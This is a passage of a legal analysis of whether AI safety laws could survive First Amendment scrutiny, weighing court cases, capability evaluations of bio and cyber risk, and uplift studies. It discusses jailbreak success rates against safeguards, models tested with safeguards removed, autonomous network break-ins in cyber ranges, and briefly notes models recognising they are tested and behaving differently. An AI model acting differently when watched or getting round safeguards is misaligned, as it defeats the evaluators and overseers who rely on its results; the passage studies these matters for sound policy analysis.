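That last exception closely fits the worst fears about AI models, and it applies whatever the developer intended. But the Supreme Court has not adopted Volokh's scheme, and the exception leaves open how likely the disaster must be. A textbook that could contribute to a plague only if many other things went wrong is hard to put in the same category as a complete protocol.

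An intent requirement is particularly hard to apply to a general-purpose model. When a developer trains the model, there is no recipient yet, and when the model answers a question, usually nobody at the company reads the exchange. The user may have a criminal purpose, but a law restricting the model's release applies to the developer. A developer with millions of users can be nearly certain that some of them mean harm, but section 842(p) would not normally cover that kind of statistical knowledge.

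The Supreme Court took a similar view of statistical knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which interpreted an antiterrorism statute rather than the First Amendment. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued three social media companies. The justices unanimously held that the companies did not become accomplices just by knowing that terrorists were among the users of services open to everyone.

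A test based on knowledge could also favor companies that don't know how their models are used. A company that monitors its chatbot may discover that a user is planning an attack, and if it keeps helping, it starts to resemble someone who knowingly teaches an attacker, as in section 842(p). A developer that releases an open-weight model doesn't see what people ask it, so it would not learn of the plan. A legislature worried about catastrophe would probably want to cover the open-weight developer at least as much, since that developer cannot keep safeguards in place. A law that did so could not rely on intent, so the state would need much better evidence of causation.

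### AI-generated images of abuse

Image generators are now putting *Ashcroft* under pressure. Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children who do not exist, and with transferring such images to a minor. They alleged that Anderegg made the images on a laptop with the image model Stable Diffusion. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), decided on 25 August, the Seventh Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the possession charge was unconstitutional, but the other charges remain.

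The ruling rests on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects people who keep obscene material at home. The government needed a compelling reason for an exception, and it argued that the images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real images and hinder investigators. Judge Lee, writing for the court, found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of these arguments in *Ashcroft*. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology but said they had to follow it.

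The court's treatment of the evidence is more useful to AI lawmakers than its discussion of the home. *Ashcroft* had left room for the government to prove a stronger causal connection, but the government did not try. Lee compared the government's 2025 brief with its *Ashcroft* brief and found the same argument about grooming in both. The judges also consulted research themselves, but it was inconclusive. In a U.S. Sentencing Commission study, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. This does not show that the images caused the conduct, and according to an earlier Commission report, most research suggests that they do not in the absence of other risk factors.

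A state defending an AI law could make the same mistake. If its lawyers respond to a precedent about weak evidence by repeating that the danger is obvious and technology has advanced, a lower court will probably follow the precedent. They would do better to produce a measurement that nobody had in 2002.

Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. He cited testimony that AI-generated images take up investigators' time and make it harder to identify real victims. Thomas said in 2002 that a similar problem might one day justify a narrow restriction. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that AI-generated material on this scale warrants at least a fresh look at *Ashcroft*'s reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the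 law.

Other judges have been more receptive to these prosecutions. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports that a trial court refused to dismiss charges that Cody Prater, an Ohio man, received and possessed obscene AI-generated images. A jury then convicted him.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification", which means using software to alter a photo of an identifiable person so that it realistically shows an intimate body part the original did not. The law applies to the companies that provide the software, and the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use its service this way. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can edit images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

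The state can easily show an actual problem. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), three women told legislators that a man they trusted had made sexual images of them, and one said he had done the same to more than 80 others. One of the three missed two months of work and went into debt. Legislators also received an estimate that users of one social media site's new AI tool had made 3 million realistic sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. The estimate came from an advocacy group, but the problem would be serious even if the true numbers were a tenth as large.

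The causal chain is also short. The harm still depends on a user's decision to make the image, but the model's output is the abusive image itself. The user needs no laboratory, materials or special skill. Sharing the image adds to the harm and takes only a few clicks. A pathogen protocol, by contrast, hurts nobody until someone does a lot of difficult work with it.

xAI therefore attacks the law mainly for covering too much. It calls the law an overbroad, content-based ban, and TechSpot reports its warnings that the ban could cover pictures of shirtless men and that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) adds that the law has no exception for consent, so it could penalize a company when people edit photos of themselves. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but turned against the final one. Minnesota replies that the speech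 rights at stake belong to xAI's users, not to xAI, and that a company challenging a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh the others.

Minnesota had a good model for a narrower law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), its supreme court held that a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent survived strict scrutiny. That law applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the subject had not consented, whereas the nudification ban requires no proof of what the company knew. The image-sharing law also had exceptions for purposes such as reporting crimes and medical treatment.

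Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, identifies that absence as the issue the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, may settle. xAI's position is helped by *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The justices feared that booksellers would sell only what they had time to inspect. A company facing a large penalty for every bad output has a similar reason to block many harmless ones. Minnesota could answer that software can check images much faster than a bookseller can read. However, any filter that catches nearly all the abusive images will also block some innocent ones.

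No court has yet given a reasoned answer to these First Amendment questions. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in July and again on 4 September, largely because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Frank's remark that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. The U.S. Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

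On 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused the law while it considers xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it is little guide to how the judges see the evidence. The appeal was still undecided when Kosseff wrote on 4 November. If Minnesota loses, the most likely reason is the law's breadth or its lack of a knowledge requirement. A state with much weaker proof of harm than Minnesota's would be unwise to copy either feature.

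### A pathogen model, link by link

Suppose a state bars developers from releasing any model that gives expert-level help with making pathogens more dangerous. A developer sues, and the court applies strict scrutiny. The state claims that releasing such a model would make a mass-casualty attack more likely, which depends on several causal steps.

| Link | Who controls it | What the state could prove |
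|---|---|---|
| The model can give accurate, expert-level help | Developer | Most of it, by testing the model |
| The released model will give that help despite its safeguards | Developer at first, then users who try to get round the safeguards | Much of it, by trying to defeat the safeguards |
| Someone who wants to cause mass deaths uses it | Attacker | That such people have existed, but not how many there will be |
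| The help adds something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere | Depends on the attacker's skill and other sources | Part of it, through uplift studies on harmless tasks |
| The attacker obtains materials and equipment | Attacker and suppliers | How easy some purchases are, but not whether an attacker would succeed |
| The attacker does the laboratory work and releases the pathogen | Attacker | Very little directly, since nobody can ethically run the experiment |
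| Many people die | Depends on the pathogen and the public health response | A range of estimates from past outbreaks and models of disease |

The state would have better evidence about the model than about potential attackers. Further testing can reduce doubt about the model, but it can't show how many people want to use it to kill. The state would need historical cases, criminal investigations and intelligence for that. It could cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that tried and failed to make effective biological weapons before it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That case proves that a group can have both money and murderous intent, but it also supports the developer's point that the laboratory work is hard.

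The harm a model adds depends partly on how many people attempt an attack. If *A* groups or individuals a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁*, the expected number of additional successful attacks a year is *A × (p₁ − p₀)*. To use invented figures, with ten attempts a year and a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, the model would add 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. With one attempt a year, it would add one every 250 years. This tenfold difference comes entirely from *A*, which no test of the model can measure. The formula also leaves out anyone who attempts an attack only because the model makes it look possible, and the state would have even less evidence about them.

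A reasonable estimate of these quantities would answer part of Kennedy's objection in *Ashcroft*, because the potential for later crimes would no longer be unquantified. It would not make the connection more direct, since the attacker would still have to make several choices after reading the model's answer. A judge who took "direct" literally could therefore rule against the state however good its figures were. That reading seems too strict for a case about mass death. Most ways that information contributes to a disaster involve someone's later choice, and Kennedy's complaint that the connection was "remote" is best read as being about both how many steps it involved and how weak it was.

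The developer would also cite *Bartnicki* and ask why the state does not regulate the attacker's later steps instead, for example by making suppliers check who buys dangerous materials. Such a law would restrict conduct and raise few free speech problems. The state would have to show that these checks would miss some attackers whom a limit on the model would stop.

The legislature could avoid some of these problems by instead requiring a developer to cut off any user it knows is planning an attack. The state would then have evidence about a particular person and would not need to estimate *A*. Such a law would resemble section 842(p) more than a ban on release would. But it would not stop an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it in private.

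## Capability evaluations as proof of an actual problem

Capability evaluations let a state test two links in the chain from a model to an attack fairly directly: whether the model can give expert-level help, and whether it still gives that help once the developer has added safeguards. The results for the newest models are hard to dismiss, but evidence about models is not the proof about harm that *Playboy* and *Brown* required.

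### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators cannot have a model help with a real biological attack and measure the harm, so they begin by choosing a harmless proxy task that draws on similar knowledge, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. They then compare the model's score with a baseline, usually the average score of human experts or the score of an earlier model.

Evaluators then have to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. A model with web search, software tools and plenty of computing time will do better than one that has to answer straight away. The Decoder reports that in one hacking test, the best models kept improving as they used more computation. A low score can therefore mean that the evaluators stopped too early, at a point where a determined attacker might keep going.

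Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same mark as one that can't answer correctly. Developers often get around this by testing a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. Its scores indicate what the model is capable of, which may be much more than an ordinary customer can get out of it.

Someone must also decide which results count as dangerous. Developers publish their thresholds and results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (The two are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is open only to vetted users.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain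 and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

The company judges whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds by weighing all the test results together. Some individual tests have cut-off scores, but none of the thresholds is a number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. A state that copied such a threshold into law would need to answer that question. Two of the seven justices who voted against California's video game law did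 so because its definition was too vague, and "significantly help" could be challenged for the same reason.

### Virology

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which people mostly learn by working in a lab. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

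On a virology troubleshooting test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. A developer's lawyer would argue that a high score can't be necessary for working with viruses, since working virologists get fewer than a quarter of the questions right, and that nobody has shown it is sufficient. The state could reply that real virologists ask colleagues with other specialties for help, and that a model that beats individual specialists at troubleshooting could fill that role for someone who has no such colleagues. That reply is plausible, but it depends on an interpretation of the score that the test itself cannot confirm.

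Anthropic combined the VCT with several other measures.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's mark for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Two long tasks on designing a way to acquire a pathogen | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Designing DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade suppliers' screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
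| Biology experts' rating of the help they got, from 0 to 4 | 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's | Median of 2 |

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The experts' ratings are closer to what a court would want to know, but there were few of them. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. A third rated it 0, meaning it gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

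Reviewers also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes than people who did not. This is a problem for a state relying on CB-1, which concerns attackers with only basic training, because they may be less likely to catch the mistakes.

In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered pathogen. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is some evidence that a model can make up for missing expertise, though there were only five teams and none worked without the model. Anthropic ran two similar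 exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Both sides could quote Anthropic's own conclusion about CB-1. In the summary of the September system card, the company judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, it wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident about this and that it had treated earlier models as having such capabilities to be conservative. The developer would also cite Kennedy's point in *Playboy* that a cautious company may take precautions against a danger that hardly exists. A judge should still give the company's assessment some weight, because Anthropic knows the model better than anyone and has accepted burdensome restrictions because of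 it. But the assessment is about what might be true, and the state loses under strict scrutiny if the court is left unsure.

### Breaking into networks

The evidence about hacking is better, because evaluators can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built several. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The network was small and weakly defended, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell from its tests of Mythos Preview whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

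A partial answer came by December in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a harder range with stronger security controls. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one that the designers did not know about. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

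The attack was easier than a real one because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a company that notices an intruder can shut it out, and a model that nobody is watching doesn't have to hide its activity. The extra access is more realistic than it sounds, because real attackers often start with a stolen password. Still, a developer could fairly say that the institute has not yet shown that the models can break in from the intended starting point.

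Other tests support a more limited conclusion. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, used challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but it still failed about 62% of them. OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for a company to take precautions, but it is much weaker evidence in court, where the state must prove that an actual problem exists.

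### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measured exploitation, into one index and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

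The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded publicly was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A state might cite that increase as proof of an actual problem, but the program also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than earlier tools.

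Scalia rejected California's studies in *Brown* partly because they showed correlation rather than causation, and the graph of recorded flaws has the same weakness. The index of benchmarks avoids this problem because everyone agrees that the model produced the exploits. A state would do better to rely on the index alone, since the developer would focus on attacking the graph at trial if the state used both.

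### Whether the tests measure what they claim to

All the biology tests depend on proxy tasks, which are usually defended on the ground that the knowledge overlaps. A cell culture fails for much the same reasons whether or not the virus in it is dangerous. That defence is sound, but it weakens the state's case, because a test of knowledge that applies equally to harmless viruses also measures what vaccine researchers need. A law that restricted models with high VCT scores would mostly restrict help with lawful science, and the closer the overlap, the harder it is to call that law narrowly tailored.

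A second objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. The VCT partly answers this, because its questions are practical and many include images like those a researcher would have to interpret. But recognising a failed experiment in a picture is a different skill from running a successful one. Only experiments that compare people working with and without a model can show how much its advice helps in the laboratory.

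Models may also have seen the test questions, or something close to them, during training. This is a serious concern for benchmarks built from known software flaws, such as CyberGym, which uses 1,507 of them, because a model could have read about both the flaw and its repair. The risk is much smaller for Zero Energy, which was new and had no planned solution to memorise. A model also could not have memorised the bugs that Mythos Preview found, because they had gone unnoticed for years in heavily tested software. The VCT is more exposed because it has been in use since 2025, so a state that wants to rely on it should ask for results on questions that experts wrote after the model's training ended. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a low score less reassuring but does little to explain a high one.

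Capability evaluations also have more mundane problems. Epoch AI found that part of the argument over Mythos Preview arose because people were comparing results from an early version with results from a much stronger one from April. Several older benchmarks were so easy that they could not separate the best models from one another. And when Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 (0.59 to 0.56) to slightly behind it (0.55 to 0.59). Differences of a few hundredths of a point evidently mean very little, but the gap between these models and the experts' 0.221 is far too large to explain in that way. A court could therefore accept that the models outscore virologists on the test while rejecting a legal threshold that depended on a few hundredths of a point.

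Given these replies, a court could reasonably find that current models have expert-level knowledge of practical virology and can break into some fairly secure networks when nobody is defending them. I doubt a developer would succeed by challenging the tests themselves.

### Present ability or potential exposure

The state would argue that it now has the kind of field test that the government lacked in *Playboy*. Zero Energy is about as close to such a test as anyone can legally run, and it found an ability that exists today. If "actual problem" is read as a requirement of proof, a danger can count before it has hurt anyone, just as a crack in a dam is an actual problem before the dam fails.

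The developer would reply that water, unlike a person misusing a model, needs no motive to cause harm. It would also point out that there was little doubt in *Playboy* that the scrambling was faulty, but the government still lost because it could not show how often children saw or heard anything. Similarly, a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but no test can show how often someone would use it to cause a catastrophe and succeed.

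The developer has the better argument on biology. A VCT score doesn't measure how many people want to start a pandemic, or whether they could get the materials and do the work. Treating the score as the whole problem would repeat the mistake of counting every home that could have received signal bleed. The score is still valuable as proof of one link in the causal chain, and a state without it would have trouble beginning its case.

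The argument about hacking comes much closer to proving an actual problem. The model itself carries out the attack, so the state does not have to prove that a person could follow its instructions, and courts will readily accept that criminals want to break into company networks. But how much damage would follow remains uncertain. A break-in at one simulated company falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in New York's definition of catastrophic risk. The state would have a stronger case if it defended the law as a response to serious computer crime, but then it would have to show that the law was tailored to computer crime rather than to catastrophes.

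Mark and Scher conceded that a court might see capability tests as tests of speech, because evaluators mostly read the text a model writes. In a cyber range, however, evaluators check whether the model got into the network. A law aimed at that ability looks more like a regulation of conduct and may never face strict scrutiny. A law against explaining how to culture a virus looks much more like a restriction on speech, and the evidence supporting it is weaker. A state could not defend a limit on biology answers by citing Zero Energy, because *Brown* requires proof about the speech that the law restricts.

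### Tests without safeguards and products that have them

The most impressive results come from models that the public cannot use. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards used in public deployment. A developer would quote that warning and argue that a state cannot justify restricting one product by testing another.

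The strength of that argument depends on what the law does. If it requires developers to keep safeguards on models above some level of capability, tests without safeguards are the right evidence, because they show what the public could get if a company removed the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage," an admission that helps the state. Such tests are also directly relevant to open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards themselves.

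If the law bans the release of any model above that level, however well protected, the state would have to show that the protected product is dangerous, which requires evidence about how often safeguards fail. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts against Astra would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and treats risky users more strictly, so the true chance could be far lower. One answer is also not a completed attack. But the figure shows that the safeguards sometimes fail, so the results without safeguards are still relevant to the public version.

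The state could add that companies may later remove their current safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. No law required Anthropic to keep the remaining blocks, so a legislature could reasonably want something firmer than a company's current policy.

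But the August change helps the developer at least as much. Anthropic made it to reduce false positives, or harmless requests that the safeguards had blocked. If a state had written the original settings into law in June, the law would have blocked many lawful answers about biology, and the company could not have corrected the mistake without the legislature's approval. On this evidence, a law that required developers to prevent a short list of dangerous outputs, and let them decide how, would be easier to defend than one that specified the safeguards.

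## Uplift studies as proof of causation

Uplift studies measure how much further people get with a model than with a search engine. A capability evaluation can show that a model outscores virologists on a test, but it doesn't make this comparison. Uplift studies are the best evidence a state could offer that a model's answers make an attack more likely, but so far the measured effect has mostly been smaller when the tasks were more realistic.

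### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to a group that may use AI models and the internet or to a control group that may use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks. Because chance decides who gets a model, the groups should have similar skills and motivation on average, so a large gap in their results is probably due to the model.

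Random assignment addresses Scalia's complaint in *Brown* about correlational evidence. People who ask a chatbot about virology may already know more biology than people who don't, but that difference cannot explain the results if researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot.

The internet-only control group addresses a different complaint, that cartoons had the same effects as video games. Anthropic's stated reason for the comparison is that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The comparison is also useful in court because both groups can use textbooks, videos and forums, so the gap between them measures what the model adds. But the comparison is becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI summaries and researchers have to block them to keep the control group free of AI.

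Participants work on harmless proxy tasks, as models do in capability evaluations. Graders should not know which group did the work, since an expert who expects AI to help may mark the AI-assisted work generously. But participants always know whether they have a model, so enthusiasm or discouragement could explain part of any difference between the groups. Careful researchers also register their main outcome before they see the results, which stops them from choosing whichever outcome looks best.

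### Attack plans on paper

In the first trials, people wrote plans for a biological attack, which experts then graded. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the think tank RAND in January 2024, reports one such trial, with 15 small teams and models from the summer of 2023. The trial found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

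OpenAI tested GPT-4's effect on 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study's findings as definitive, given their serious limitations. The studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date.

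In 2025 Anthropic found a much larger effect with Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help its policy was meant to guard against, and released it under stricter safeguards.

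A state would like to cite that result because it comes from the developer itself. But with 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually able participants can shift the average substantially. A higher score also does not mean the plan would work.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a far larger planning trial on a model that Amazon had not yet released. They recruited 527 people, most of whom were required to have taken at least one relevant college course, and gave them scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some planned with the model, some planned without it, and others wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with the model the next day. The graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

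The researchers called uplift "material" only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. In chemistry, experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 69% of the cases they assessed, yet found no improvement in the technical quality of the plans. An opponent of an AI law could use that result against any state that relied on capability evaluations alone, because it shows that a model can teach at an expert level without improving the technical quality of its users' plans.

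The radiological result also has problems. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, which is not the same as random assignment, and a court would want to know exactly how they did it. Amazon then trained the model against the weakness and updated its filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A state that relied on the first round would have to explain why Amazon's own remedy was not enough.

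### Biology questions at a computer

The most impressive results come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

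The paper reports this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two conditions. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. A state's lawyers should use the smaller number, because the developer's statistician would correct the larger one in court.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, so AI lifted them above the expert average of about 22%. This large effect answers part of the objection that a benchmark measures only the model. But only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Alternating is a reasonable way to control for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for generalizing about all potential attackers. The 47 people who did the coding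 tasks had technical backgrounds, and the researchers assigned them at random.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, on which people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hardest part of the task, finding that paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help with finding and digesting published material. Such help could still be dangerous, but a developer would compare it to help from a good librarian.

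The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The novices therefore failed to get the most out of the models, and more skilled users might have seen more uplift.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and an introduction to AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the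 internet alone. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing them.

The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%).

The other results favored AI somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but participants partly chose whether to attend, so the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

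After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled the tasks in a further statistical analysis and estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI as without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

### What a null result can rule out

A null result means that researchers did not detect an effect. There may have been no effect, or the trial may have been too small to reveal one. The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how often the control group succeeds, and novices rarely succeed at hard laboratory work.

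Suppose that 5% of people succeed with only the internet. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. If *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. If the model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, the bracket equals 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing that by the squared difference, 0.0025, gives 55, so *n* is 7.84 × 55, or about 430.

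| Success rate with the model | Compared with 5% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Twice as high | About 430 |
| 15% | Three times as high | About 137 |
| 20% | Four times as high | About 72 |

With about 76 people in each group, the laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fourfold rise but had, by the same method, only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 5%. Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, based on the control group's actual success rate. They had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

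The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A fourfold increase is well outside that range, but both a doubling and a halving are within it.

The state has to prove that AI helps novices. This trial's result is consistent with both a doubling and a halving, so it leaves the judge unsure, and under *Playboy* the state therefore loses on that issue. The trial also does not prove that AI fails to help novices, but the developer does not have to prove that.

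The state's best figure from the trial is the pooled analysis's 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little on a typical task. Judges do not have to follow the scientific convention on statistical significance, and 85.5% would be enough if the state only had to show that some help was more likely than not. But the researchers had not planned the pooled analysis in advance. A very small improvement would also count as help, and *Brown* suggests that a small effect will not justify restricting speech.

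A larger trial would be affordable. One of the first trial's researchers puts its cost at $1.9 million in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost about $11 million, but the actual figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and setting up the first trial took four people more than a year. Even so, a judge might reasonably ask why a state with an important law to defend had not paid for a larger trial.

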